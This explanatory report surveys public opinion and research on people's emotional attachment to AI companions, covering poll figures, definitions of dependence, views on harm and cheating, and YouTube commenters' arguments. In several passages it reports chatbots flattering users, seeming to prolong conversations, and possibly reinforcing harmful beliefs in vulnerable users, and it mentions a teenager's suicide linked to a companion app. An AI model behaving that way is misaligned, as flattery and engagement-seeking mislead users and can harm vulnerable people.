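# Emotional attachment to AI companions: what the public thinks, and the arguments from loneliness and access to care

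## What is an AI companion, and how many people are attached to one?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for company, comfort or intimacy, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some people tell it about their day or ask it for marriage advice. Others confide secrets to it, call it a friend or carry on a romance with it. Companies build and sell companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, specifically for these uses. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, also do many other jobs, such as drafting letters and writing code, and only some of their users treat them as companions.

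Companion apps appear to have large audiences. Singapore Management University notes that Replika claims more than 42 million users worldwide and that Character.AI reportedly has 20 million a month, more than half of them under 24. Replika's figure doesn't show how many people came back after a first try. Most companionship probably happens on general-purpose chatbots. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, 83% of the Americans who counted as companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, 64% had used Gemini, and only 8% had used Character.AI. Those shares cover use of any kind, so they don't prove that the personal conversations took place on ChatGPT, but it is hard to see where else most of them could have happened.

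People have confided in chatbots since the 1960s. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching users' words to stock patterns and turning their statements into questions. Weizenbaum was alarmed that even people who knew how it worked confided in it. ALICE, a chatbot from the 1990s, had many more patterns, but its programmers had still written them in advance. Replika, a phone app designed to be a personal friend, came out in 2017. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that composes new text from statistical patterns in a very large amount of writing. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on people whose companion software changed or disappeared, links the deeper involvement of today's users to two features that these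 models added, replies that adapt to the person and stored context from earlier conversations. The review treats this link as an association because nobody has isolated the cause.

### Attachment, reliance and dependence

A person is emotionally attached to a chatbot, in the everyday sense, if they feel a bond with it and losing it would hurt. The term does not imply a diagnosis. Emotional reliance is the habit of turning to a chatbot for comfort or support. Dependence is reliance that a person cannot easily give up, or that damages other parts of their life.

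Attachment, reliance and dependence don't always occur together. One of Elon's respondents described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without judgement, but added, "I don't feel a relationship with it." This respondent relies on AI for something serious without being attached to it. Someone who is fond of a Character.AI character and visits it once a month is somewhat attached to it but hardly relies on it. A widower who talks to Replika every evening relies on it and is probably attached to it too, but calling him dependent would require something more, for instance that he has stopped returning his daughter's calls or has tried and failed to cut down.

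Hours of use are a poor guide to how much someone depends on an AI companion. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes, about research on older people, that the same amount of chatting can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role in how someone copes with distress. Familiarity and affection can explain why a person wants to return to a conversation, but dependence concerns how much the person needs it to manage distress and whether they keep control over their use.

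Loneliness is also different from social isolation. Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer human contact than one wants, while social isolation is having few human contacts, whether or not this distresses the person. A student with a dozen friends can therefore be lonely without being isolated. Another of Elon's respondents, whose health conditions keep them at home, said they relied on AI to meet their social needs. That answer shows that the person is isolated and relies on AI, but not how lonely they are.

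### How the question changes the count

Elon reports that 27% of US adults online are "AI companion users". From 18 to 22 May 2026, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults who use the internet, narrowed them to a sample of 4,031 that resembled the census population, and gave the full questionnaire to the 1,000 who qualified. To qualify, a person had to use a language model at least occasionally and to have used it in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These were romantic chat, company when lonely, talking about feelings, role-play, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, and entertainment.

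Two-thirds of the group (66%) had used AI for that last purpose, to entertain themselves, far more than chose any other purpose on the list. Someone who had asked ChatGPT for a limerick just once would count. The group also includes a respondent who wrote of AI, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me." Lee Rainie, the center's director, acknowledges in the introduction that some of these people may be playing with a novelty. Elon University's announcement, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), was less precise and applied the words "significant emotional or social" to the whole 27%.

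How many would remain without amusement? The published shares overlap, because people could tick several purposes, so they give only a range. The next most common purpose, advice on personal matters, drew 38% of the group. At least that many had a purpose other than amusement, which puts the corrected figure somewhere between 10% and 27% of adults online. For the narrower purposes the arithmetic is exact:

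- 20% of the group had used AI when feeling lonely, and 20% of 27% is about 5% of internet-using adults.
- 9% had used it for romantic chat, which comes to about 2.4%.

Sampling error on the group's answers, 3.68 points at most, shrinks to about one point when one restates them for all adults online.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked about each purpose for using chatbots separately (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half of them used chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 10% of all adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship, and 25% for fun or entertainment, which Pew listed separately.

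The gap between Pew's 4% and Elon's 27% comes largely from what Elon included on its list. The two surveys used different methods but agree quite well on similar uses. Elon found that 5% use AI when lonely, and Pew found that 4% use it for companionship. In Elon's survey, 38% of the 27% use it for personal advice, which is about 10% of everyone surveyed and matches Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice. The match is partly luck, because the wordings differ slightly and so do the populations (adults online in one survey, all adults in the other).

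Wording affects the results even within a single questionnaire. Elon asked about loneliness in three ways. When respondents ticked purposes from a list, 20% chose feeling lonely. When asked whether they used AI when "lonely or depressed", 23% said yes, and 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Similarly, 32% ticked discussing feelings as a purpose, while 50% agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts in front of them, and the word "sometimes" makes the loneliness statement easier to agree with. Depending on the loneliness question used, 5%, 6% or 10% of American adults online turn to AI out of loneliness.

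Adults under 50 are much more likely than older adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support, however the question is worded. In Elon's survey, 36% of adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 counted as companion users, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those over 65. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows a steeper decline with age. The share getting emotional support from AI falls from 20% among adults under 30 to 13%, 4% and 2% in successive older groups, and the share getting companionship falls from 7% to 6%, 2% and 1%.

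Surveys of young people produce the highest numbers and the widest spread. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published the largest of these surveys in November 2026. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, the researchers questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between late May and late August, with support from the Pinterest Impact Fund. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up.

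Differences in who was surveyed help explain the gap between the 33% here and the 7% among Pew's adults under 30. Gallup's respondents were younger, and most lived outside the United States, in countries where young people often use AI more. Only about 20% of young people in the US, Canada and the UK used AI daily, against almost 40% in Brazil. The surveys also used different sampling methods. In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used nonprobability online samples, which are not drawn at random from the population and may overrepresent people who spend much of their time online. The 33% is therefore a rough figure for young people who are online across a mixed set of countries, not an estimate for young Americans.

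Figures from other youth surveys vary widely. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* gives 72% for American teenagers, but this counts anyone who had used one at least once. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that included conversation practice and role-play as well as friendship and romance. The American broadcaster KEYT reported on a study in which 15% of young people were in relationships with "personified AI" characters. The roughly fivefold gap between 72% and 15% is unsurprising,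 because the first figure includes anyone who has tried an AI companion and the second includes only those in a relationship with one.

Across the countries Gallup surveyed, a median of 93% of young people had a close in-person friend. A third used AI as a companion and only about 7% lacked such a friend, so most of the young people with AI companions had human friends too. But those who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than those who did not. The researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people seek out AI, whether AI companionship changes people's social lives, or whether some other circumstance explains both. A survey at a single moment can't settle that question, and making progress on it takes experiments or studies that follow the same people for months.

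### How strong the bonds are

Using an AI companion doesn't necessarily mean being attached to it. Elon asked its 1,000 companion users several questions about attachment. The right-hand column below converts their answers to shares of all internet-using adults by multiplying each percentage by 27%.

| Answer | Companion users | All adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | about 10% |
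| Consider the AI a friend | 31% | about 8% |
| Would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters | 24% | about 6% |
| Would rather have a conversation with AI than with friends or family | 11% | about 3% |

If emotional attachment means a bond whose loss would hurt, the third row comes closest to measuring it. It suggests that roughly one in sixteen American adults who are online is attached to an AI companion. The figure is uncertain because people are not very good at predicting what they would miss, and someone might miss a handy source of advice without feeling any bond to it. Another 40% of companion users would miss it "a bit", and 36% not at all.

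Most companion users (59%) still preferred conversations with friends and family, while 27% valued both about equally. When asked whether the AI was a friend, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated than that. Many seem drawn to AI because they can speak freely. In the survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and the same share agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. Yet only 31% had "a lot" of trust or more that their conversations were private.

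Even these people, who are the most favourable to AI companionship, had complaints. Thirty-five per cent said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy. Twenty-seven per cent felt that it wanted to keep them talking, and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality. One in five had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

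A majority also predicted that AI will increase social isolation and loneliness in society. Yet only 7% said their own chatbot at times made them feel lonely, and 6% said it discouraged them from talking with other people. After a conversation, 77% often or sometimes felt better and 16% felt worse. So users mostly fear for others. They may be right, if heavier or more fragile users fare worse than they do. They may equally be overlooking effects on their own lives, because it is hard to notice gradual changes in how much you see other people.

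### Attachment and addiction as psychologists use the words

In psychology, "attachment" has a stricter meaning, which comes from research on infants and their caregivers. An attachment figure is a safe haven to turn to when distressed and a secure base from which to explore with confidence. The attached person seeks to be near the figure and suffers when separated from it. *Human-AI attachment*, a review of how people form intimate relationships with AI, describes a dispute over whether this concept fits chatbots. Some scholars object that studies of human-AI "attachment" have drifted from the classic definition, and would reserve the word for people who seek out the AI when upset, feel safe or comforted with it, and show marked distress when they lose access. The review also cites studies in which some apps, including Replika, evoked this kind of behaviour.

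Elon's survey covers parts of the definition. Fifty-one per cent of companion users agreed that talking to AI helps when they are stressed or upset, which sounds like a safe haven, but people also get relief from things they aren't attached to, such as a hot bath. The published totals don't show whether the same people gave all the relevant answers, and expecting to miss something is weaker evidence of attachment than visible distress when it is gone.

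Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 peer-reviewed publications on trust, reliance, attachment, companionship and dependence, and concluded that these labels refer to different processes. Only 22 of the publications reported original data, and Yan graded 16 of those as weaker evidence and six as moderate. Yan worked alone and did not keep complete records of the searches, which weakens the synthesis, but its low grades are consistent with the other research. There is good evidence that many people feel a bond with an AI companion, but not that the bond works like a child's with a parent or one spouse's with another.

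Addiction is a more contested word, and there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of studies of "problematic" AI use, finds that many researchers borrow the framework of behavioural addiction, which psychologists developed for activities such as gambling. The usual signs of behavioural addiction are salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more and more of it) and withdrawal (stopping is unpleasant). Some researchers adapt criteria from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and others adapt questionnaires about gaming or social media.

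Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that the framework does apply. They suggest that a chatbot's apparent attentiveness and empathy can lead users to form a relationship with it, and that intensive use may then reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis about a small group without estimating its size. Critics reply that there is too little evidence of harm and impaired functioning to call this addiction, and they warn against treating an ordinary habit as an illness. The opposite risk is that people with a real problem go without help because it has no name.

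Questionnaires can't settle this dispute while researchers disagree about what they should measure. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 chatbot users a dependence questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76%. If dependence means use that is hard to give up or that damages the rest of a person's life, 76% is hard to believe, given that over a third of Elon's companion users would not miss their personal conversations with AI at all. More likely, the scale counts regular use and liking the product as mild forms of a disorder.

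## What does the public think of turning to chatbots for emotional support?

About twice as many Americans think chatbots hurt lonely people who turn to them for support as think they help. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. Respondents said whether chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support, answering separately for loneliness, depression and stress.

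| Support for | More to help | More to hurt | Not sure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |

"Hurt" was never the majority answer, and for stress slightly more people were unsure than chose it. But among those who chose either "hurt" or "help", about two-thirds chose "hurt" for loneliness and depression, and 57% did for stress.

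These answers are beliefs about what happens to users, not moral judgments. Someone can think that chatbots make lonely people lonelier and still believe adults should be free to use them, or think that chatbots do comfort people and still find it sad that anyone turns to them. The answers also don't show whether respondents pity, respect or look down on the users.

Pew also didn't specify what chatbots should be compared with. A respondent who pictures a chatbot replacing an evening with friends will probably answer "hurt", while one who pictures it replacing an evening alone may answer "help". The loneliness argument depends on the second comparison, because it claims that AI companionship is justified when it relieves loneliness that human company is not relieving. So the 39% don't necessarily reject that argument.

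Most respondents were also judging something they don't do, since only about one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support. They presumably formed their views from what they think of AI in general and from the news, which has included the deaths of several teenagers whose families blame chatbots. People are less gloomy about the effects on their own lives. When Gottfried and colleagues asked how chatbots affect people's own happiness and relationships, the most common answer was that they neither help nor hurt.

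People who expect harm from a technology don't always reject it, either. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) analysed a nationally representative household survey of 10,294 adults in 31 Chinese provinces, which covered eleven uses of AI, including medical robots and self-driving cars. Perceived benefits were the best predictor of acceptance. Perceived risks deterred people much less consistently, and in some contexts those who saw more risk were more willing to adopt AI. Ding and colleagues suggest that a known risk may deter people less when they trust the authorities to control it. That explanation may not apply in the United States, and the finding concerns AI in general, but it is a reason not to assume that people who think chatbots hurt lonely people would never use one.

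### Would people do it themselves?

Many Americans say they would not consider using a chatbot for company. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens from 1 to 5 April, asked about 23 tasks that people might give to AI. More people ruled out conversation for companionship than any other task. Sixty-nine per cent had not done it and would not consider it, compared with 50% for advice on a personal matter and 42% for health advice.

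People were similarly resistant to AI therapy. Two-thirds said they would be uncomfortable working with an AI therapist on a smartphone app rather than seeing a therapist in person, and 24% said they would be comfortable. This question does name an alternative, but in-person therapy is a high standard for an app to meet. The poll doesn't show how people would answer if they couldn't get an appointment for six months.

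Respondents were most certain about whether they themselves could become attached to a chatbot. Most (77%) said they probably or definitely could never form a deep emotional bond with a chatbot companion, and 86% said the same about a romantic relationship. Only 12% and 7%, respectively, were unsure, far fewer than in Pew's questions about other people.

Such predictions are good evidence of how people feel about the idea now, but weaker evidence of what they would do. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* cites an analysis of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which only 6.5% of those in a relationship with a chatbot had meant it to become romantic. Most of the others would presumably have answered "probably not" beforehand too.

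### Why the young are both keener and more worried

In Pew's June survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely users, although they also use chatbots for emotional support more than any other age group. The last column of this table excludes respondents who were unsure or chose "neither".

| Age | More to hurt lonely users | More to help | Not sure | "Hurt" among those who took a side |
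|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

Young adults have the highest share of "hurt" answers mainly because so few are unsure. Among people with an opinion (last column), the oldest are the most negative, and the difference is larger for depression (80% of those over 65, against 64% of those under 30). Young adults are also twice as likely as the oldest group to say that chatbots help. For stress, young adults split almost evenly, 32% to 30%.

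Familiarity probably explains much of the difference in certainty. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots. Among those over 65, 20% had heard a lot and 30% had heard nothing at all. Gottfried and colleagues also found that people who had heard a lot about AI were half as likely to be unsure about its effect on society as people who had heard a little (8% against 16%), but about equally likely to expect a bad effect (39% against 41%). These two comparisons concern AI as a whole and don't adjust for age or education.

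The evidence is mixed on another possible explanation, that young adults are more pessimistic about AI in general. In the February survey, 48% of them expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of those over 65, and the decline from group to group resembled the one for loneliness. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 randomly dialled adults, found no such pattern. In that poll, 78% of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) and 82% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964) were very or somewhat concerned about AI. At most 2% of either generation failed to answer. The two polls asked different questions, so this isn't a clean test, but it fits the idea that the generations differ less in how pessimistic they are about AI than in how readily they say "not sure".

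Young adults may also have more firsthand knowledge of the subject. In YouGov's April poll, 8% of those under 30 said that a close friend had had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and another 8% said that an acquaintance had. Hardly anyone over 65 gave either answer. Perhaps some young people have watched a friend withdraw, or have disliked something about their own use. Testing this would require a comparison of users and non-users of the same age, which Kikuchi and colleagues don't provide.

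### Ethnic differences, and three that barely appear

Asian Americans were the only ethnic group in Pew's survey to lean clearly positive. On loneliness, 37% of them said chatbots do more to help and 25% said they do more to hurt. White adults were the most negative (16% help, 43% hurt). Hispanic adults (23% help, 35% hurt) and Black adults (21% help, 30% hurt) fell in between, and Black adults were the most often unsure. Asian respondents also leaned positive on stress (34% help, 21% hurt) but were almost evenly split on depression (30% help, 26% hurt). The Asian figures cover only English speakers, so they may miss recent immigrants.

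In June, Kikuchi and colleagues found modest differences or none by gender, education or income in views on chatbots for lonely people. That is a little surprising, because views on AI in general differ considerably by gender and income. In the February survey, 29% of men but only 17% of women expected AI to be good for them personally, as did 34% of people with high incomes and 17% of people with low incomes. Women are slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support, which might offset their greater distrust of AI, though that is a guess.

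Asian Americans' general attitude toward AI does match their view of its effect on loneliness. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of them expected AI to be good for them and 20% expected it to be bad. Their greater optimism persisted after the researchers accounted for gender, age, income and education. The June survey doesn't establish whether this optimism explains their answers on loneliness.

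Some research has directly examined a cultural explanation. New Savanna's *There is cultural variability in attitudes toward chatbots* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the abstract of two studies by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, with 1,659 participants in all. In the first, 675 university students imagined talking to a chatbot and to a person. Students of East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot more, relative to the person, than students of European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of somebody else bonding with a chatbot, and more approving of it.

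The researchers traced part of this gap to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities such as a mind or feelings in things that aren't human. The reasoning is that a chatbot makes a more plausible friend if you tend to see it as able to understand you. They also considered whether East Asians are simply more used to social chatbots, but exposure alone did not fully account for the difference, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. Both results come from imagined scenarios and a small number of cultural groups. "Asian" in an American survey also includes people of Indian or Filipino descent, and a study of East Asians may reveal little about them.

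### Indonesia and Britain

Opinion varies even more between countries than between groups of Americans. *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (Dawn, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, covers a YouGov survey of 9,912 people in six economies. Half of Indonesians thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human connection and sexual wellness, as did 34% of people in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain.

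Star X Gen, a Tokyo media company, commissioned the survey, which asked about a broad category of products, from chatbots to sex dolls. A British respondent who pictured a doll may have answered quite differently from one who pictured ChatGPT. Across all six places, only 17% would consider using a sex doll, and 59% would not. The question behind AFP's country figures also combined connection with sexual wellness, and people may well expect one without the other. A separate question, on whether these products would make people happier through emotional support, is closer to the use of chatbots for comfort. It drew more optimism, at least among those aged 18 to 24 (48%, against 32% for connection and sexual wellbeing).

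The results only loosely fit YouGov's description of a profound split between Western and Asian markets. On this question, Japan is much closer to the United States, which is four points lower, than to Indonesia, which is 26 points higher. The 91% of Britons who did not predict an improvement do not necessarily see a threat, since some may expect no effect or not know.

Optimism about AI in general is one likely reason for Indonesia's high figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on Ipsos polling in 30 countries, places Southeast Asian nations among the most hopeful about AI. More than 80% of Indonesians expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Sentiment in Britain and Germany has improved since 2022 but is still less positive than in parts of Asia. Unfamiliarity may also matter in Britain. Quinn's *Could AI Replace Human Friendship?* reports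 another YouGov survey in which only about 14% of UK adults were familiar with the idea of AI companions. Those open to AI companions mostly saw them as useful tools, not friends.

The six-economy survey and Pew's survey differ on age, but their findings can both be true. In the six-economy survey, nearly half of adults under 35 expected AI companions to make people happier through emotional support, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Pew found young Americans the most likely to see harm, but also the most likely to say "help" on loneliness, at 23% against 11% of the oldest group. AFP's figures for the six-economy survey give the share who expected an improvement, which leaves out young people who expected harm. The questions also differed, since the six-economy survey's concerned humanity over the next decade and Pew's concerned people who use chatbots now because they are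 lonely.

### Is an AI romance cheating?

Polls on infidelity come closer to a moral judgement, and their results vary widely. Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American internet users in early July 2026 and found that 24% consider flirting with AI a form of cheating. *Only Half Of Adults Consider An AI Romance Cheating* (Scotty, 2025), a post by a Texas radio presenter, reports that 49% say it is cheating and 33% say it is not, citing *Artificial Romance*, a survey of 1,012 US adults by Vantage Point, a Texas counselling firm. A third poll, by the Kinsey Institute and the website DatingAdvice.com, put the share at 61%, according to Gizmodo. In Britain, *Is Chatting to AI considered Cheating?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that 30% hold the vaguer belief that AI cheating is a real issue in modern relationships.

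| Poll | What respondents judged | Called it cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Talker Research | Flirting with AI | 24% |
| Vantage Point | A romantic or intimate relationship with AI alongside a human one | 49%, or about 67% |
| Kinsey Institute and DatingAdvice.com | Sexting or forming a romantic connection with a chatbot | 61% |

Much of the spread seems to come from what people were judging. Many couples would forgive a partner for flirting with another person, but sexting or having an ongoing relationship with someone else is more serious.

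Vantage Point has two figures because it offered three answers: such a relationship is not cheating, it is cheating and unacceptable, or it is cheating but acceptable. The 49% matches the second answer alone. Adding the third, roughly 18%, brings the total who called it cheating to about two-thirds. The headline's "only half" therefore leaves out people who called it cheating but considered it acceptable.

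The age pattern also depends on which answers are counted. Vantage Point stresses that adults under 30 were the most likely to answer "cheating and unacceptable", at 57%, compared with 42% of those over 60. When everyone who called it cheating is counted, only the over-60s stand out, at 50%, compared with 67% of those under 30, 70% of those aged 30 to 44, and 71% of those aged 45 to 60. Talker Research also found young adults stricter than average. It reported that 36% of Generation Z called flirtation cheating, although 27% of Generation Z had had such a conversation.

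The other possible explanation is sampling. In Vantage Point's survey, 28% of respondents claimed an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI, while in YouGov's April poll, 1% said they had ever had a romantic one. Gizmodo found the 28% hard to believe and advised readers to treat the survey, which Vantage Point ran on SurveyMonkey, as an informal poll. If the survey drew an unusual number of people in such relationships, or of people who weren't answering seriously, its figures on cheating are doubtful too. The stated margin of error, about three points, accounts only for chance variation, not for these problems.

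The polls differ in both wording and sample, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the different results. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning the different versions to people in a single sample. Until then, it is safer to conclude that many Americans see a sustained AI romance as a betrayal of a human partner, and that fewer see flirting that way, than to quote any one percentage. Even this conclusion covers only people who have partners, since someone who would be furious if their spouse sexted a chatbot may not object to a widow doing it.

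### Limits on chatbots, especially for children

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the polls don't show clearly what they want for AI companions. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Regulating AI covers everything from jobs to weapons, so a person could agree without having thought about companionship.

In YouGov's more specific April poll, respondents each judged whether publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do ten things, drawn at random from a list of fifteen. Large majorities would forbid the plainly dangerous ones. For example, 86% said AI should not be allowed to encourage self-harm or give instructions for it. The list did not include companionship, romance or emotional support.

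The poll questions closest to emotional support are about medicine. Fifty-nine per cent would not allow AI to provide definitive diagnoses or treatment plans, and 54% would not even allow it to provide medical information that stops short of a diagnosis. Yet 30% in the same poll had used AI for health advice. This may mean that people are quick to endorse a ban in a survey, particularly when the item is listed with illegal drugs and weapons. A poll about banning chatbots from comforting people might have the same problem.

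In YouGov's survey, 55% of respondents thought it a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools, 16% thought it a good idea and 29% were unsure. The question didn't distinguish between younger and older children, or between homework help and companionship, and people can think something is a bad idea without wanting the law to forbid it. But *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Anderson, 2026) reports that supporters of such a ban outnumber opponents across major demographic and partisan groups. Some of their reasons, such as worry about compulsive use, could apply equally to companion apps, though others, such as bullying by classmates, apply much less to a private conversation with software.

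The public supports regulation but has little faith in those who would carry it out. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Democrats are more doubtful than Republicans about both. The share of Democrats who distrust the government on AI has grown by 20 points since 2024, while the share of Republicans who do has fallen from 70% to 61%.

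## What arguments do people make when they discuss it in public?

Pollsters rarely ask people to explain their answers. Comments under a news video do contain reasons, in the commenters' own words, though they can't show how many people hold a view. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* (Shekhar and Mabaso, 2026) analysed 8,757 YouTube comments on a *60 Minutes Australia* television report about people in love with AI companions. The report had nearly 1.8 million views when the researchers collected the comments in March 2026.

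The report opens with a retired American professor who calls her AI companion her husband and would trust him "over a lot of people". An Australian software engineer who built a companion app for women then suggests that such companions may be nearly universal within five to ten years. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney accepts that the bonds are psychologically genuine for users, but calls AI companionship a threat to public health that needs urgent regulation. The report ends with a boy of 14 who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot and took his own life in February 2024. His mother wants to hold the company responsible.

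This makes the comments harder to interpret. Someone who wrote "so sad" may have meant the professor's marriage or the boy's death. A report that ended with the professor would probably have drawn different comments.

### What the software counted

Shekhar and Mabaso first ran all the comments through VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of a text, mainly from a dictionary of rated words. It classed 38.9% as positive, 35.3% as negative and 25.8% as neutral.

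The researchers conclude from this near tie and their reading of the comments that people are divided about AI companionship. The scores only weakly support that conclusion, because VADER measures the tone of the words, not the writer's opinion of AI companions. For example, a woman who defends her chatbot by describing an abusive husband will use many negative words, while someone who dismisses chatbots by praising the love of a real family will use positive ones. The program also misses sarcasm and can't tell when a commenter repeats another person's words to disagree with them.

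A second word list, which links words to particular emotions, has the same weakness. Words linked to trust appeared in 44% of comments, words linked to joy and to fear in 36% each, and words linked to disgust in 25%. A comment warning people never to trust a chatbot would probably count towards the 44%.

The researchers also used topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Nearly half the comments (47%) fell into one general cluster, with words such as "human", "relationship" and "lonely". The smaller clusters are more informative. About 9% of comments expressed alarm or sorrow at the state of society, 8% centred on the word "real", and 3.5% compared the report to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an operating system.

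Shekhar and Mabaso closely read 527 comments, made up of the 70 with the most likes and up to seven of the most-liked replies to each, and sorted the arguments into five themes. They did not count how many comments fitted each theme, and unpopular opinions may be missing, since few people would have liked them. All five themes appeared again in 120 random comments from other threads. The researchers were already looking for those themes, however, so this check shows that the arguments are widespread under the video but does not rule out others.

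### A refuge from other people

The commenters who defended AI companionship most directly often said that people had hurt them. One liked AI because "it does not mentally abuse me the way my ex-partner did". Another wrote, "AI is not replacing real connection, it's replacing disappointment". An autistic commenter who had been bullied and exploited all their life said that having an AI to talk to was better than having no one.

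The usual loneliness argument compares AI with being alone, but many of these people were comparing it with being mistreated, so telling them to meet more people does not answer them. In *Ceci N’Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real*, an opinion piece for Fair Observer, Collu (2026) makes the related point that for people who have nobody, the alternative to an AI companion may be no connection at all.

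Shekhar and Mabaso suggest that the choice looks "less like dependency and more like self-protection". It could be both, since a person might turn to a chatbot after a violent marriage for good reasons and still find, two years later, that they can't give it up. The researchers also couldn't verify what commenters said about their lives, and people defending themselves against strangers have a motive to describe their choices favorably.

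### Whether the intimacy is real

Commenters argued longest about whether love for an AI companion is real. Those who said it isn't argued that the software has no feelings and cannot know anyone. One wrote, "It's not connecting," because a language model assembles fragments of text.

Some defenders accepted that the companion is artificial but replied that the user's feelings are still real. One compared the bond to a long-distance relationship. Another pointed out that readers love the characters in *The Lord of the Rings* while knowing they don't exist.

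Other commenters questioned the standard, saying that human relationships are often dishonest too. One argued that a man who believes a real woman loves him may be just as deluded. Another said that at least an AI companion will not turn out to have a wife. A third wrote, "Many peoples so called affection is an illusion too."

This reply is effective against the claim that users are giving up real love for a fake, because many of these commenters had no real love to give up. It is much weaker against the claim that the chatbot feels nothing, which remains true or false however badly husbands behave. (Whether a bond needs two parties who can care is a philosophical question that the commenters mostly didn't pursue.)

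People also want practical care from a partner, which has little to do with sincerity. One critic doubted that an AI companion could bring anyone chicken soup or take them to the doctor. That is a good objection, but another commenter said that, in their experience, male partners leave when you get sick. Someone with that history did not get this care from a human partner either.

### Lonely communities, agreeable software and the companies that sell it

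Many commenters blamed loneliness on the disappearance of neighbourly life and the shortage of places to meet without spending money, rather than on personal failings. One said that friends from work forget you the day after you change jobs. Another objected to the advice to "get out more" because some people join clubs, talk to dozens of others and still make no meaningful connection.

People who blame society for loneliness can still disagree about AI companions. If society has left people isolated through no fault of their own, it seems harsh to begrudge them a chatbot. But if the remedy is more places to meet, a cheap private substitute may make it easier for everyone else to neglect the problem. Some commenters thought technology had caused much of the loneliness and was now being sold as the cure.

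Both critics and users worried that AI companions agree too readily. One commenter said that a good therapist, by contrast, helps people challenge their limitations in a safe way. Another valued having a husband who disagrees with her. Someone who had tried several chatbots liked the encouragement up to a point but wanted "a little pushback". In Elon's survey, about a third of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

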